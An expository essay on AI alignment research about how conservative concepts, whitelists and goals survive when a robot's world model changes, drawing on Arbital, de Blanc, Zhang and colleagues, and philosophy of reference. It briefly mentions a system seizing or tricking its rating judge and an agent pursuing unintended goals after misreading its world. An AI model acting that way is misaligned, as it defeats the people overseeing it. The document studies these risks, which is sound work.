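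How narrowly a learner can draw the boundary depends on the concepts it has. A learner without the concept of primes can't narrow the nine odd numbers from 3 to 19 down to the seven primes. One with more peculiar concepts could narrow the set further. The rule "numbers from 3 to 19 that are three away from a multiple of eight" admits only 3, 5, 11, 13 and 19. Hardly anyone would mean this, but if the learner already had a concept for it, the rule would count as both simple and narrow.

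A conservative entry can shrink when the model gains a concept, provided the robot relearns the entry from the original examples. Suppose an update teaches the robot about solvent residue. If it re-examines the 200 approved items and finds that none had any, it can add "no solvent residue" to the rule, even though the householder never refused a can. If it also learns about days of the week, and all 200 items happened to arrive on weekdays, it could exclude anything that arrives on a Saturday by the same reasoning. Only the preference for simple rules prevents this, and that preference doesn't take into account whether a property matters.

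Two burritos can look identical in a photograph when only one contains poison. Arbital therefore proposes drawing the boundary of the permitted category around the system's model of what caused the photographs, not around the photographs, but this doesn't help if the model has no concept of toxins.

Conservative planning may help in that case. A conservative plan achieves its goal by the usual means, such as cooking a burrito from shop ingredients instead of building it with molecular machinery. In Arbital's other example, a computer game character that can fly stays on the ground while moving a box across a room, because the players in its examples did. Familiar methods tend not to change properties that the model doesn't represent. Shop ingredients, for example, are nearly always free of iodine-131, whether or not the cook has heard of it. Similarly, the household robot would take packaging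 from the places the householder takes it from and put it in the bin she uses. If only an unusual plan will work, the robot could flag the unusual step and ask her about it, though she may not understand the risk any better than the robot does.

Arbital doesn't claim that this is enough for a very capable system, which might search everything inside a conservative category for the instance that scores best by some other measure. That instance could be dangerous. A possible defence is to reject any instance that is the only one of its kind with the special property the system is looking for. But it isn't clear how to state this rule, because every planned event is special at least in having been planned by the system.

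In the comments on the page, readers asked whether a conservative concept is anything more than a classifier that tries hard to avoid false positives. One proposed a loss function that weights false positives a hundred times as heavily as false negatives and adds a term for simplicity. The reply was that the training examples may be ambiguous in unknown ways. Weighting false positives more heavily doesn't help if no example contains ricin, because a rule that admits ricin then produces no false positives in training to penalize.

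*Open-Category Classification* suggests a loss that would train a classifier to answer "unknown" by default. An ordinary classifier that separates cats from everything else draws one surface through the space of possible pictures, so a picture unlike anything in training still falls on one side or the other. The proposed loss has a term for errors, a term for complexity and a term that grows with the proportion of the space the classifier assigns to known classes. The complexity term discourages the classifier from drawing a contorted surface around the training pictures alone. One reader suggested multiplying the error by the proportion assigned to known classes, then noticed that a classifier could bring the product to zero by answering "unknown" to everything.

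The volume is easy to calculate for a decision tree by counting the inputs that reach each leaf. Calculating it is intractable for a neural network that classifies photographs, so the post suggests compressing the pictures into fewer dimensions and estimating the volume there, but leaves the experiments for later. The result would depend on the chosen dimensions, much as the number example depends on the available concepts. For example, shrinking the volume would not exclude solvent residue if no dimension recorded it.

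The post also discusses an older framework called "Knows What It Knows", in which a learner avoids mistakes by deferring to a human a limited number of times. Its guarantee relies on all cases coming independently from one fixed distribution, which is no longer true when a household starts buying paint thinner.

### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano (2016), an alignment researcher, objected that designers shouldn't have to build conservatism in. He felt hopeless about situations where designers hope the system will extend "burrito" to new cases as they intended. He contrasted this with situations where designers have a judge, a process they can run, and define a burrito as whatever the judge would accept given enough time. The learner then earns reward for making acceptable burritos. If "definitely a burrito" is an easy concept to learn, the learner can earn high reward by making only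 things that fit it, so ordinary training should produce the cautious behaviour.

Yudkowsky replied that generalising conservatively from a few burritos looked much simpler than defining an ideal judge, who would have to account for every poison that people could detect with enough computing power. He also asked whether Christiano was assuming a rating machine that the system could neither seize nor trick using poisons its builders had never heard of.

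Christiano answered that the main question was how powerful the judge must be. If the judge evaluates only one burrito in a hundred, each evaluation can use 50 times the resources that went into making the burrito, and judging will still use only half as many resources as production. He thought a judge modestly more powerful than the producer would probably be enough. He said the biggest open problem for his approach was how to make such a judge win.

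His argument is strong where a test exists and somebody knows to run it. But if only one case in a hundred is checked, a consistent fault gets through 99 times on average before a check catches it. That would be tolerable for cartons but not for poison, unless the checks happen before anyone eats.

Yudkowsky's argument is stronger for hazards that nobody has thought of. Five burritos from a good kitchen are free of iodine-131 even if no judge has heard of it, so approved examples can carry information that nobody meant to include. A conservative learner can use that information once its model represents the isotope, whereas a learner that depends on a judge must also wait until the judge can recognise it.

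### Noticing that the examples fit more than one idea

A cautious system could also notice that its examples are ambiguous and ask what the user meant. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* starts with an old fable about a neural network that seemed to have learned to spot tanks in a forest. All the photographs with tanks had been taken on sunny days and all the photographs without tanks on cloudy days, so the network had learned to recognise sunshine.

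Asking the user for help in the usual way would make this worse. A system that has settled on brightness will try to find the right threshold by showing the user patches of random pixels at middling levels of brightness. The user doesn't know what is going on and truthfully answers "not tanks" each time. These answers refine the wrong concept, so the system ends up counting only very sunny pictures as tanks.

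Arbital suggests several ways to find the other candidates. The system could block the concept it learned first and see whether it can learn a substantially different one from the same examples. It could also generate random cases of the learned concept and check whether they differ consistently from the real examples. The household robot might generate random examples of packaging, including jars, cans and medicine bottles, and compare them with the 200 items the householder approved. If many of the generated items once held chemicals and none of the approved ones did, the robot could ask the householder whether that difference matters.

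A commenter argued that a reasonably sophisticated system could already predict what a human would say about two rival classifications, so the real difficulty is making it care. The reply was that a system may still be using induction to work out who the user is and what she wants, and it can't treat those answers as settled in the meantime. A more basic limit is that the robot can only find rival classifications that its concepts can express. The manufacturer should therefore repeat the search whenever an update adds a concept, even if an earlier search found nothing.

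### Keeping the background as it was

Armstrong proposed a way to preserve unmentioned properties without asking about them. He used the model's distribution Q, since log Q(e) is low when an environment e is unlike anything the model leads one to expect. He called a reward that takes this into account feature-preserving. A simple version adds the two terms:

R(e) + α log Q(e),

where R is the reward from training and α is a positive number that sets how much typicality counts.

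Suppose that discarding a carton is worth 1, doing nothing is worth 0, and α is 0.1. If the house ends up in an ordinary state to which Q assigns a probability of 0.1, the second term is −0.23 (using natural logarithms), so the robot scores 0.77 for discarding the carton and −0.23 for doing nothing. If discarding it would leave the house in a state to which Q assigns a probability of one in a million, the second term is −1.38 and the total is −0.38. The robot then scores higher by leaving the carton alone, even though nobody told it what was wrong with that state.

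Armstrong's other formula multiplies log Q by the gap between the current reward and the highest reward in training. This seems worse, because the gap is zero when the reward reaches that maximum, so the formula no longer penalizes strangeness.

Armstrong thought the feature-preserving reward was almost certainly too restrictive as it stands. If the model includes the date, every day after training has a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. If all the people in the training examples share some trait, the system incurs a penalty for dealing with anyone who lacks it. He suggested adding more positive and negative examples, such as humans and robots respectively, so that the reward itself covers the difference. Designers could also let chosen features move outside their usual range, as time must, or let two features that used to go together vary separately. In healthy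 people, digestion and the brain both work, but a medical system might need to prioritize the brain. He warned that each such freedom adds ways for things to go wrong.

Gaining a concept creates another problem. If the robot carries the old score over by projection, a clean carton and a contaminated one still get the same score. To protect against solvent residue, the engineers would have to estimate a new Q from the original examples, described in the new model's terms. But the new Q will also treat every accidental regularity in those examples as normal, which brings back the problem of weekdays.

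### Asking before changing anything unlisted

A commenter once compared Turner's whitelist with a method from Satinder Singh's laboratory, in which the agent instead asks the user what it may change. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh describe the world by a set of features, such as whether a door is open or a carpet is clean. Some features are free, meaning the agent knows it may change them, and others are locked, meaning it must never change them. The rest are unknown, and the agent treats them as locked until the user says otherwise. It then looks for the best plan that changes only free features.

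In the main example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The fastest route crosses a clean carpet and would dirty it. Two slower routes each require the robot to move a box and open a door. The slowest route avoids the boxes but also goes through the door. The robot doesn't know whether it may dirty the carpet, open the door or move the boxes, which might hold something fragile.

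The robot limits its questions to relevant features, which are those that the best plan would change under some possible set of answers. The carpet, the door and the two boxes are relevant. A third box and another door are not, because no best plan would change them. An algorithm finds the relevant features by starting with the best plan when nothing unknown is locked. It then locks the features that this plan changes, finds the best plan still available, and repeats until no new features appear. In this example it can skip 11 of the 16 combinations of the four relevant features.

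If the robot may ask only a few questions, it chooses the set with the smallest maximum regret, which is the most points it could lose by asking those questions instead of better ones. Suppose the carpet route is worth 10 points, the box routes 8 and 7, the slowest route 5 and failure 0, and the robot can ask about one feature. If it asks about the carpet, it loses at most 5 points, which happens when only the door is free. If it asks about the door, it loses at most 10, which happens when only the carpet is free. Asking about a box gains nothing, because the box routes also need the door. The robot therefore asks about the carpet.

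This default suits a whitelist well, but Zhang and colleagues assume that the agent knows the complete model of its environment and lacks only the user's preferences. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) objects that designers can't assume they can specify all the relevant constraints. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) describes a robot whose model leaves out the effect of its actions on a rug. The robot may dirty the rug by pushing a box across it, and it can't ask about the rug first because its model contains no such feature.

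When an update adds the missing feature, the feature is locked because its status is unknown, so the robot stops dirtying the rug until somebody says whether it may. This caution can also leave the robot with no permitted plan. If it learns to measure dust in the air, and every movement stirs some up, it can't even cross the room. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, a later paper by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, addresses this problem with an algorithm that tries to minimise the number of side effects it asks about before it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

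Even a complete set of features may not protect an entry such as "discard packaging". The scheme restricts what the robot changes, and throwing a can away doesn't change what it used to contain. The lock applies to the can only if the model has a feature that the action does change, such as whether the household bin contains solvent.

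## When a permitted category has no counterpart in the new model

An update can also remove a permitted category. Suppose the manufacturer replaces the robot's object classes with a model of surfaces, weights and how things bend. The new model may predict the robot's surroundings better, but nothing in it corresponds to "packaging", the category the householder permitted.

### The agent that believes only in atoms

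Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* sets out the standard example, Yudkowsky's diamond case. Some designers want an agent to make as much diamond as possible. They know that diamond consists of carbon atoms, each bonded to four others, but nobody has discovered the atomic nucleus yet. The agent's world model represents each atom as a token with a type number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The agent measures diamond by counting the type-6 tokens whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 tokens.

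The agent has unlimited computing power and considers every possible universe of such atoms. For each universe, it can work out what its webcam would show. It favours the simplest universes that match what the webcam has shown so far and chooses the action it expects to produce the most diamond.

Then experiments reveal nuclei and quantum effects. A person would conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons. The agent can't reach this conclusion, because it gives a probability of zero to any universe in which atoms have parts, and no evidence can raise a probability of zero. But indivisible atoms can still form a computer that simulates quantum physics. The agent therefore comes to believe that its universe contains a giant computer of this kind, which controls what the webcam shows.

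This is the simplest explanation available to the agent, although it sounds absurd. Suppose describing the computer takes a million bits, and explaining each surprising reading by a special arrangement of atoms takes ten. After 100,000 such readings the two explanations are equally long, and after that the computer is simpler.

The agent now tries to maximise diamond in the universe outside the simulation. Arbital says it isn't obvious what the agent would do, but the agent has no reason to make the diamonds its designers wanted. It would behave exactly the same way if it believed in quarks but was indifferent to every universe that contained them.

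Forbidding the ontology to change keeps every whitelist entry well defined, but it forces the system to describe new things in old terms. The diamond agent failed because its ontology never changed. Similarly, if the robot's model has classes only for lifeless objects, the robot may mistake a sleeping cat for a soft parcel and throw it out as packaging. Current systems with a fixed vocabulary carry a milder form of this risk.

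The diamond agent never has an ontological crisis, because its goals and beliefs share one ontology that it never abandons. But it can still fail to produce the real diamonds its designers wanted. Other agents do change their ontology, and de Blanc (2011) points out in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* that the original goal may then no longer be well defined. A household robot could fail in either way, depending on whether the update keeps its old classes or replaces them.

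The robot is unlikely to overturn physics, but Arbital predicts trouble much earlier, when a system finds a more efficient way to represent something familiar. A practical system would also represent the world at several levels, modeling wings when it designs an aircraft and atoms when it does chemistry. If the robot's new model still has a level that contains whole objects, "packaging" may have a counterpart there. According to Arbital, there was no known formal theory of how an agent should assign probabilities across such levels.

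### Rebinding "carbon" and "person"

Rebinding attaches an old term to something in the new model so the interpreter can apply the term again. The diamond agent could rebind "carbon" by counting nuclei with six protons wherever it used to count type-6 tokens. The rule is easy to state for carbon, but Arbital had no candidate formula for rebinding in general.

Connecting an old category to a new model is partly a factual matter. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, David Lewis argued that the laws connecting an old theory with a new one need not be separate assumptions, because they may follow from the new theory once the old terms are defined. Suppose "carbon" means whatever makes up diamond and soot and forms four bonds. If nuclear physics shows that atoms with six protons do all this, it follows that carbon atoms have six protons. Lewis concluded that reducing the old theory to the new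 one is sometimes unavoidable.

Carbon-14 is harder to settle this way. It forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has eight neutrons instead of six. The designers had never heard of neutrons, so they can't have had a view. *Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015) defines carbon as any nucleus with six protons, however many neutrons it has, so carbon-14 counts. Arbital's page on ontology identification suggests finding carbon in a new model by searching for six small things of one kind near six of a second kind and six of a third, with bonds to four similar clusters. Read strictly, this pattern excludes carbon-14. Neither source argues for its treatment of the extra neutrons.

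How to redefine a permitted category depends on what the permission is for. Someone who lets a machine use carbon in water filters may want to exclude carbon-14 because it is radioactive, while a jeweller may not mind a few atoms of it in a diamond. They can need different definitions of permitted carbon even if they agree on all the physical facts.

Arbital compares carbon-14 with chimpanzees. Suppose a designer redefines "person", which used to mean a whole human being, as a brain with certain regions and abilities. Chimpanzees have brains built much like ours, but with a smaller frontal cortex and no capacity for recursive language. People can know these facts and still disagree about whether to treat chimpanzees as persons. The new definition has to include them or leave them out, even if the designer never thought about them. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational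 Agents*, points out that many societies a few hundred years ago did not count slaves as persons, and that a machine built around that usage would now look like a disaster.

Rebinding is therefore a question of fact in the clear cases and a value judgment in the rest. Arbital suggests first working out how to rebind "carbon" to at least the ordinary kind, then finding the doubtful cases and asking about them.

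Even a clear case involves a choice. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* describes people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Some might say that heat doesn't really exist. Arbital treats this as advice to stop valuing warmth, although it sounds like a factual claim. A person could consistently take that advice or go on valuing warmth as particle motion, so consistency doesn't settle the choice. When X turns out to consist of Y, Arbital's default is to give Y the role that X had.

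That default works less well when the old category came from a mistake. If the same people had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and had decided that they valued the fluid, they could give up on warmth or look for the nearest thing to caloric, perhaps electricity. They could also start again from their original liking for warmth.

For a whitelist, going back to the original approval seems the best of these options. If the robot looks for whatever is nearest to "packaging" in a model of surfaces and weights, it might settle on things that are thin, light and hollow, and so throw out the lampshades. The manufacturer would do better to return to the items the householder approved and her reason for approving them, which was to get rid of what is left after unpacking.

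But sometimes a category should be left without a counterpart. Pärnpuu imagines a medieval designer who believes that witches cause disease and builds a machine to get rid of them. Pärnpuu finds it hard to see how anyone could justify treating the move from "witches cause diseases" to "bacteria and viruses cause diseases" as a change within one category. An entry that permitted a machine to lock up witches should match nothing in the new model. Rebinding it to the people who most resemble the old description would be much worse than leaving it empty.

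### What became of "mass" and "phlogiston"

Philosophers of science have long argued about what a term refers to once its theory has failed. Hartry Field discussed the problem in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that "mass" in Newtonian physics partially refers to both proper mass, which doesn't depend on speed, and relativistic mass, which grows with speed.

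An entry can have two successors in the same way. Suppose it lets a machine handle particles with a mass of up to 10 units. A particle with a proper mass of 9, moving at 60 per cent of the speed of light, has a relativistic mass of 11.25, so the machine may handle it if "mass" means proper mass but not if it means relativistic mass. A cautious interpreter would permit only particles that qualify under both meanings. The difference doesn't matter for the household robot, because at walking pace the two masses differ by about one part in 10¹⁷.

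Many cases are probably like the robot's. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, accepts that nothing seems to decide which of a theory's assumptions belong to a term's definition, but argues that this imprecision doesn't normally leave the term's reference indeterminate. Whether a rough definition is enough depends largely on how many candidates there are. John Norton's *Meaning spaces* distinguishes sparse spaces of possible meanings from dense ones. In nuclear physics, few things could be carbon, so a rough definition is enough to pick one out. A model of surfaces and weights might contain thousands of slightly different successors to "packaging", and a rough definition would fit many of them.

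Eighteenth-century chemists used the word "phlogiston" for a substance they thought burning things released. Some philosophers object that the causal theory of reference implies that "phlogiston" refers to oxygen. They take the theory to say that a word refers to whatever caused people to start using it, and oxygen was present whenever the chemists watched something burn. Raatikainen (2007), in *Theories of Reference and the Philosophy of Science*, replies that they have misread the theory. Its causal chain runs from earlier speakers to later ones, and the first speaker may introduce a word by description. "Phlogiston" meant roughly "the substance emitted in combustion", and since no such substance exists, the word refers to nothing. "Jack the Ripper" would also refer to no one if each of the murders turned out to have a different culprit.

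Words such as "gold" and "tiger" are different, because people can introduce them by pointing at samples. The samples still exist when a theory about them fails, which gives the householder a reason to base her entry on the 200 items she approved and not just on a description. But samples alone don't show which kind a word refers to, because each sample belongs to several kinds. A Siberian tiger is also a tiger, a feline and a mammal, and a carton is also a container and a piece of cardboard. Raatikainen accepts that whoever introduces a word has to add some description to rule out the wrong kinds. The householder would need to say that she approved these things as leftovers from deliveries.

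Philip Kitcher argued in 1978 that a term from a failed theory can refer on some occasions and not on others. When the chemist Joseph Priestley described how it felt to breathe "dephlogisticated air", he was referring to oxygen, because that was the gas he had breathed. But when he explained it as air without phlogiston, he described nothing real. On this view, the engineers should judge each use of the word "packaging" separately after an update. An approval that the householder gave while pointing at a carton may still be valid even if the written definition has failed.

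In 1945, Friedrich Waismann argued that ordinary empirical terms have "open texture", meaning that no definition of one covers every case that might turn up. If something looked and behaved like a cat but then grew to a gigantic size, our rules for using "cat" wouldn't tell us what to call it. If he is right, no definition of a permitted category in such terms can settle every future case. *Learning incommensurate concepts*, by Clatterbuck and Gentry, describes ways in which learning can produce concepts that a learner couldn't have defined in terms of its old ones. After such a change, the old vocabulary may not be able to express the question of whether something new is permitted. Designers who knew only about atoms, for example, couldn't have written a rule about neutrons.

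### Whether the list blocks or permits

When a category has no counterpart in the new model, the effect depends on where the category appears in the entry. If "packaging" matches nothing, "discard packaging" permits nothing and the robot stands idle. But if the householder wrote "discard packaging, provided no person is affected" and "person" matches nothing, the condition is always met, because no action counts as affecting a person. The robot may then discard a carton while somebody is leaning on it.

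Let P be the set of things that count as packaging and H the set of things that count as persons. The robot may discard x when x is in P and doing so affects nothing in H. Shrinking P can only remove permissions, while shrinking H can only add them. If an update empties both sets, the robot may discard nothing, because no x is in P. An update that keeps "packaging" but loses "person" is dangerous because it lets the robot discard packaging regardless of the effect on people.

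| Condition added to "discard packaging" | Category that vanishes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| if a person is watching | person | Blocks every discard |
| provided no person is affected | person | Always met |
| provided every person in the room has agreed | person | Always met |
| provided nobody except the householder is affected | householder | Becomes stricter, because she now counts as somebody else |

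A narrow concept is cautious for "packaging", which appears in a permission, but dangerous for "person" in a protective condition, because anyone the concept leaves out loses protection. The interpreter might reasonably require a probability of 0.9 before it calls something packaging, but treat anything with a probability above 0.05 of being a person as one. Doubtful cases such as Arbital's chimpanzees should likewise be left out of permissions but covered by protective conditions until somebody decides how to classify them.

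A partial loss can also do harm. Pärnpuu warns about a medical system that defines human beings in strictly biological terms and then has to operate on a cyborg. A household robot with such a definition might not classify moving the householder's artificial leg out of her reach as an action that affects a person.

The permitting failure can occur even if nobody has written a condition. In Turner's scheme, if an update removes the class "vase", breaking a vase may no longer change any object's class, so the penalty would disappear.

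Engineers can guard against this by letting the interpreter return a third verdict, "undefined", which counts as a refusal. The interpreter then has to distinguish finding no person in the room from having no usable concept of a person. The householder can run a simple test by standing in front of the camera after each update. If the robot reports that nobody is there, every entry that mentions people should stop working. The test would catch a complete loss of the category, but a robot that recognises her standing up might still miss a child asleep under a blanket.

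The householder could also state the condition positively, as "provided the robot recognises everything it will move as a lifeless object". If "lifeless object" has no counterpart in the new model, the robot stops. This wording is safer than the one about persons, though it wouldn't have protected the cat that the robot mistook for a parcel.

A dissolved entry blocks only if the interpreter can return "none of these". A classifier that has to choose one of its old labels will label something "packaging" whenever the other labels fit even less well. The diamond agent had a similar fault. The evidence made a universe with indivisible carbon very unlikely, but the agent acted on whatever possibilities remained instead of stopping. The interpreter should therefore require a minimum confidence instead of taking the best match.

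Blocking can also do harm if the entry allowed something protective, such as switching off a hob that somebody has left on. It puts pressure on the householder too. With cartons piling up in the hall, she may accept the first rebinding that gets the robot moving again.

### Getting through the next update

The manufacturer may need only a rule for rebinding "packaging" that works for the next update, not one that works under every possible physics. Arbital concedes that programmers may be able to handle the problem as it arises if they can read through the changes to a system's representation fast enough, or if routine updates leave some levels intact or define how the old model relates to the new. It counts this among the problems that people are more likely to avoid in practice. Pärnpuu thought that programmers in 2016 were already avoiding it, because they found it easier to step in by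 hand than to build a system that could manage its own changes.

This is a good argument for a robot that changes only when the manufacturer ships a tested update, but a weaker one for a robot that keeps learning at home. Suppose the robot rebinds its terms every week and each time has a 99 per cent chance of getting them all right. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance that it makes no mistake in a year is about 59 per cent. Programmers may also be unable to interpret the changes, since the parts of a neural network aren't labelled with what they represent.

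The next update may be easy or very hard, and Pärnpuu argues that people have treated several different problems as one. In the easiest cases, a "bridge law" identifies an old category with a new one, as when physicists identify heat with the motion of molecules. Other categories have several physical forms. Pain, for example, may correspond to one state in a human brain and another in a chimpanzee's, so a law that identifies pain with only one of these states will miss some cases. The hardest changes are those in which the old and new concepts have no logical connection. Before an update, the manufacturer could sort the listed terms into these groups and work mostly on those without a bridge law.

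### Asking the programmers

If the robot can't tell what "packaging" now means, it could ask somebody, but Arbital points out that the rule "ask the programmers" contains another term that may need rebinding. An agent whose rules describe programmers in terms of carbon atoms may look for them and find only quantum fields. Similarly, if the robot's rule is "ask the householder" and its old model represented her as a person with a certain face, a new model of surfaces and weights may contain no householder.

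If "householder" matches nobody in the new model, the robot has no one to ask and should stay blocked. But a rule such as "ask the householder if she is at home, and otherwise carry on" would then permit everything. Matching "householder" to the wrong person, such as a visitor standing in the hall, would also be dangerous. The robot can't check the match by asking the householder, because it would first have to know who she is.

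A commenter on Arbital's page doubted that this is a real difficulty. The commenter argued that in serious proposals the agent learns the word "programmer" from what it perceives, rather than having someone attach it by hand to part of a fixed ontology, so the agent can relearn the word the same way under a new physical theory. Six months later the commenter still thought the objection was serious and said the philosopher Nick Bostrom seemed to have reached it independently. The commenter agreed that there is some real problem in getting agents to care about things in the world, but blamed the diamond example for tempting people to write the world model themselves.

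The objection is strong against designs that use anything like a type-6 token. The robot can probably learn to recognise the householder again if it keeps photographs and recordings of her and its new model can make sense of them. But relearning doesn't settle doubtful cases, such as whether her son may answer for her now that he runs the house. Until somebody has checked what the robot relearned, the robot shouldn't rely on it to decide whose answers count.

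Arbital considers ways to make "programmer" more stable. A system might identify its programmers as the agents who caused its code to exist, and this description could survive many changes of model. Designers could instead define the programmers' answers as whatever arrives through a particular webcam, but then the system couldn't switch to a new webcam.

For the household robot, it may be simpler to keep the check out of the world model. The householder could sign her answers with a digital key, and a short, fixed program could verify the signature. The robot would then need no concept of a householder. A thief who stole the key could give the robot permissions, but the manufacturer could cancel the key without knowing how the robot represents people. The key establishes only who is answering, so the robot still has to ask a question she can understand. If its model contains only surfaces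 and weights, it should show her the objects rather than describe them.

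## Translating entries from an old model to a new one

Showing the householder real objects after every update would settle most doubts about her entries, but it would take a lot of her time. It would be better for software to work out what an old entry means in the new model. This is easy after a pure refinement whose projection the engineers know. Usually, though, nobody has written a projection down, so the software has to find a translation by comparing the two models.

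### Matching models by their predictions

De Blanc, who pointed out that a change of ontology can leave a goal undefined, also proposed a way to translate the goal into the new ontology. His method works on finite-state models, in which the world is always in one of a fixed number of states that the agent can't observe directly. When the agent acts, the world moves to a state that depends on the action, the previous state, and possibly chance. The agent's sensors then give a reading that depends on the new state.

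Two kinds of table describe the model completely. Each action x has a transition matrix Tˣ, in which each state's column lists the probability of every possible next state. The output matrix A also has a column for each state, listing the probability of every sensor reading in that state. Subscript 0 marks the old model's tables, and subscript 1 marks the new model's.

The translation uses two maps. The map φ takes a state of the new model and returns probabilities over the old states, so a new state might count as 70 per cent one old state and 30 per cent another. The map φ⁻¹ goes from old states to new ones, and despite its name it need not undo φ exactly. The agent can value a new state by averaging the values of the old states, weighted by the probabilities φ gives them.

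De Blanc wanted the maps to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states. If the models are nearly identical apart from the labels, the maps should match their states almost one to one. He therefore looked for maps that let each model be used in place of the other. To predict what action x does to a new state, an engineer could translate the state into old terms with φ, apply the old model's transition matrix T₀ˣ, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. The combined matrix, φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ, should be close to T₁ˣ, the new model's transition matrix for x.

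He measured closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For two probability distributions p and q, this is

D(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ).

It is zero when q equals p, and it is infinite when q rules out something that p allows. To compare two matrices, he added up the divergences of their columns. The best maps are those that minimise

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

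The sum that starts with T₁ˣ measures how badly the old model, working through the maps, predicts the effects of actions in the new one. The term with A₁ in front does the same for sensor readings. The remaining terms measure how badly the new model predicts the old one. (The formula as printed in the paper has an extra factor in both sensor terms, which makes the dimensions of the matrices disagree, but the text describes the comparison shown here.)

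### The corridor

De Blanc's test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions. It can move left or right, and stays where it is if it tries to walk past an end. Its sensors show only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five positions. De Blanc thought that the agent should still go to the right end or, less plausibly, to the position next to it, since the corridor is longer than the agent expected.

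He searched for the maps by hill-climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small improvements until none helps. The best of ten runs gave this φ:

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

New position 5 corresponds to old position 4, the right end, so the agent correctly walks to the right end. The new middle position counts as about half old position 2 and half old position 3.

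In the other direction, φ⁻¹ maps the old ends to the new ends. It spreads old position 2 over new position 2 (0.715), new position 3 (0.270) and, oddly, the left end (0.014). Suppose the agent is at new position 5 and steps left. The new model predicts position 4 with certainty. When the same step is predicted through the maps, new position 5 becomes old position 4, a step left leads to old position 3, and φ⁻¹ turns that into new position 4 with a probability of 0.715. This step therefore adds ln(1/0.715), or about 0.34, to the total.

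The terms computed from the published matrices total about 6.9, of which the sensor terms make up only about 0.02. The maps reproduce what the agent senses almost perfectly, and nearly all of the mismatch concerns movement. No pair of maps could remove the movement mismatch entirely, because crossing five positions takes four steps and crossing four takes three.

The choice of divergence also explains why the middle position is divided. If φ matched new position 3 wholly with old position 2, the old model would predict that one step left leads to the left end, while the new model predicts that it leads to position 2. As long as φ⁻¹ matches the left end only with the left end, the translated prediction gives the correct outcome a probability of zero, which makes the divergence infinite. Dividing the middle position avoids this.

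### Thresholds after translation

The scores below are calculated from De Blanc's matrix but are not his results, because he applied φ to a goal rather than a whitelist. Suppose a whitelist entry lets the robot stack flattened cartons at certain positions in the corridor. The score of a position in the new model is the total probability that φ gives to the permitted positions in the old model.

| New position | Score if the entry permitted only old position 2 | Score if it permitted old positions 2 and 3 |
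|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.503 | 0.999 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

If the entry permitted only old position 2, a threshold of 0.5 would admit new position 3 by a margin of 0.003. That margin is meaningless because the corridor is symmetrical, so the mirror image of φ fits both models equally well but gives a score of 0.496. Whichever map the search happened to find would determine whether the robot may stack cartons in the middle.

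The main doubt is what the householder meant by position 2. In the old corridor, it was one step from the left end and two steps from the right end. In the longer corridor, new position 2 is one step from the left end, but new position 3 is two steps from the right end. She means new position 2 if she chose the spot because it is next to the front door on the left, and new position 3 if she chose it because there is an alcove two steps from the kitchen on the right. The formula doesn't include her reasons or any examples she has approved.

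If the entry permitted both old middle positions, all three new middle positions match it almost fully. The sensors read "neither end" at exactly these positions, so a map that matched a middle position with an end would predict the wrong reading. In this example, a category translates well if it follows an observable difference, but not if it is finer than that. "Packaging" might translate well if the robot's camera can tell packaging from other things. "Packaging that never held chemicals" is more like old position 2, because the robot would have to infer it from what happened earlier.

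A threshold of 0.9 gives sensible results for both versions of the entry. It excludes the middle position when the entry permitted only old position 2, and includes it when the entry permitted both old positions. A protective condition, such as "never block old position 2", again needs a much lower threshold so that it also protects the middle position.

Even a high threshold can mislead if the score combines uncertainty about the robot's position with uncertainty about the translation. Suppose an entry permitted only old position 2. If the robot thinks it is equally likely to be at new position 2 or new position 4, its average score is 0.5, and it can find out which by taking one step left and seeing whether it has reached the end. If it knows it is at new position 3, it gets nearly the same score, 0.503, but no observation will help because the uncertainty is in the translation. If it is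 80 per cent sure that it is at position 2 and otherwise thinks it is at position 3, its average score is just over 0.9, so it passes despite the uncertain translation of position 3. The interpreter should therefore keep the two uncertainties separate. The robot can reduce uncertainty about its position by looking again, but uncertainty in the translation is a reason to ask the householder.

Engineers can find the doubtful states by translating each new state into old terms and back. In the corridor, the end positions always return to themselves, and positions 2 and 4 do so with probability 0.715. The middle position returns to itself with probability only 0.276 and is more likely to come back as position 2 or position 4. De Blanc describes the matrix for this round trip as close to an identity matrix, but that description fits the middle position poorly. A low probability of return is a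 sign that an entry may not carry over to that state.

*Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle* (2025) requires a round trip in the opposite direction, in which knowledge from a coarse model must survive translation into a finer one and back. The corridor maps come fairly close to meeting this requirement, since old positions 2 and 3 each return to themselves about 85 per cent of the time. But meeting it would not settle the status of new position 3, because the trip starts from the old positions.

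### Limits of the method

The method assumes that the old and new models share the same sensors and actions, so it does not cover a robot that gains a weighing scale or a gas sensor. Yet new sensors are an obvious way for a model to learn distinctions that split a category.

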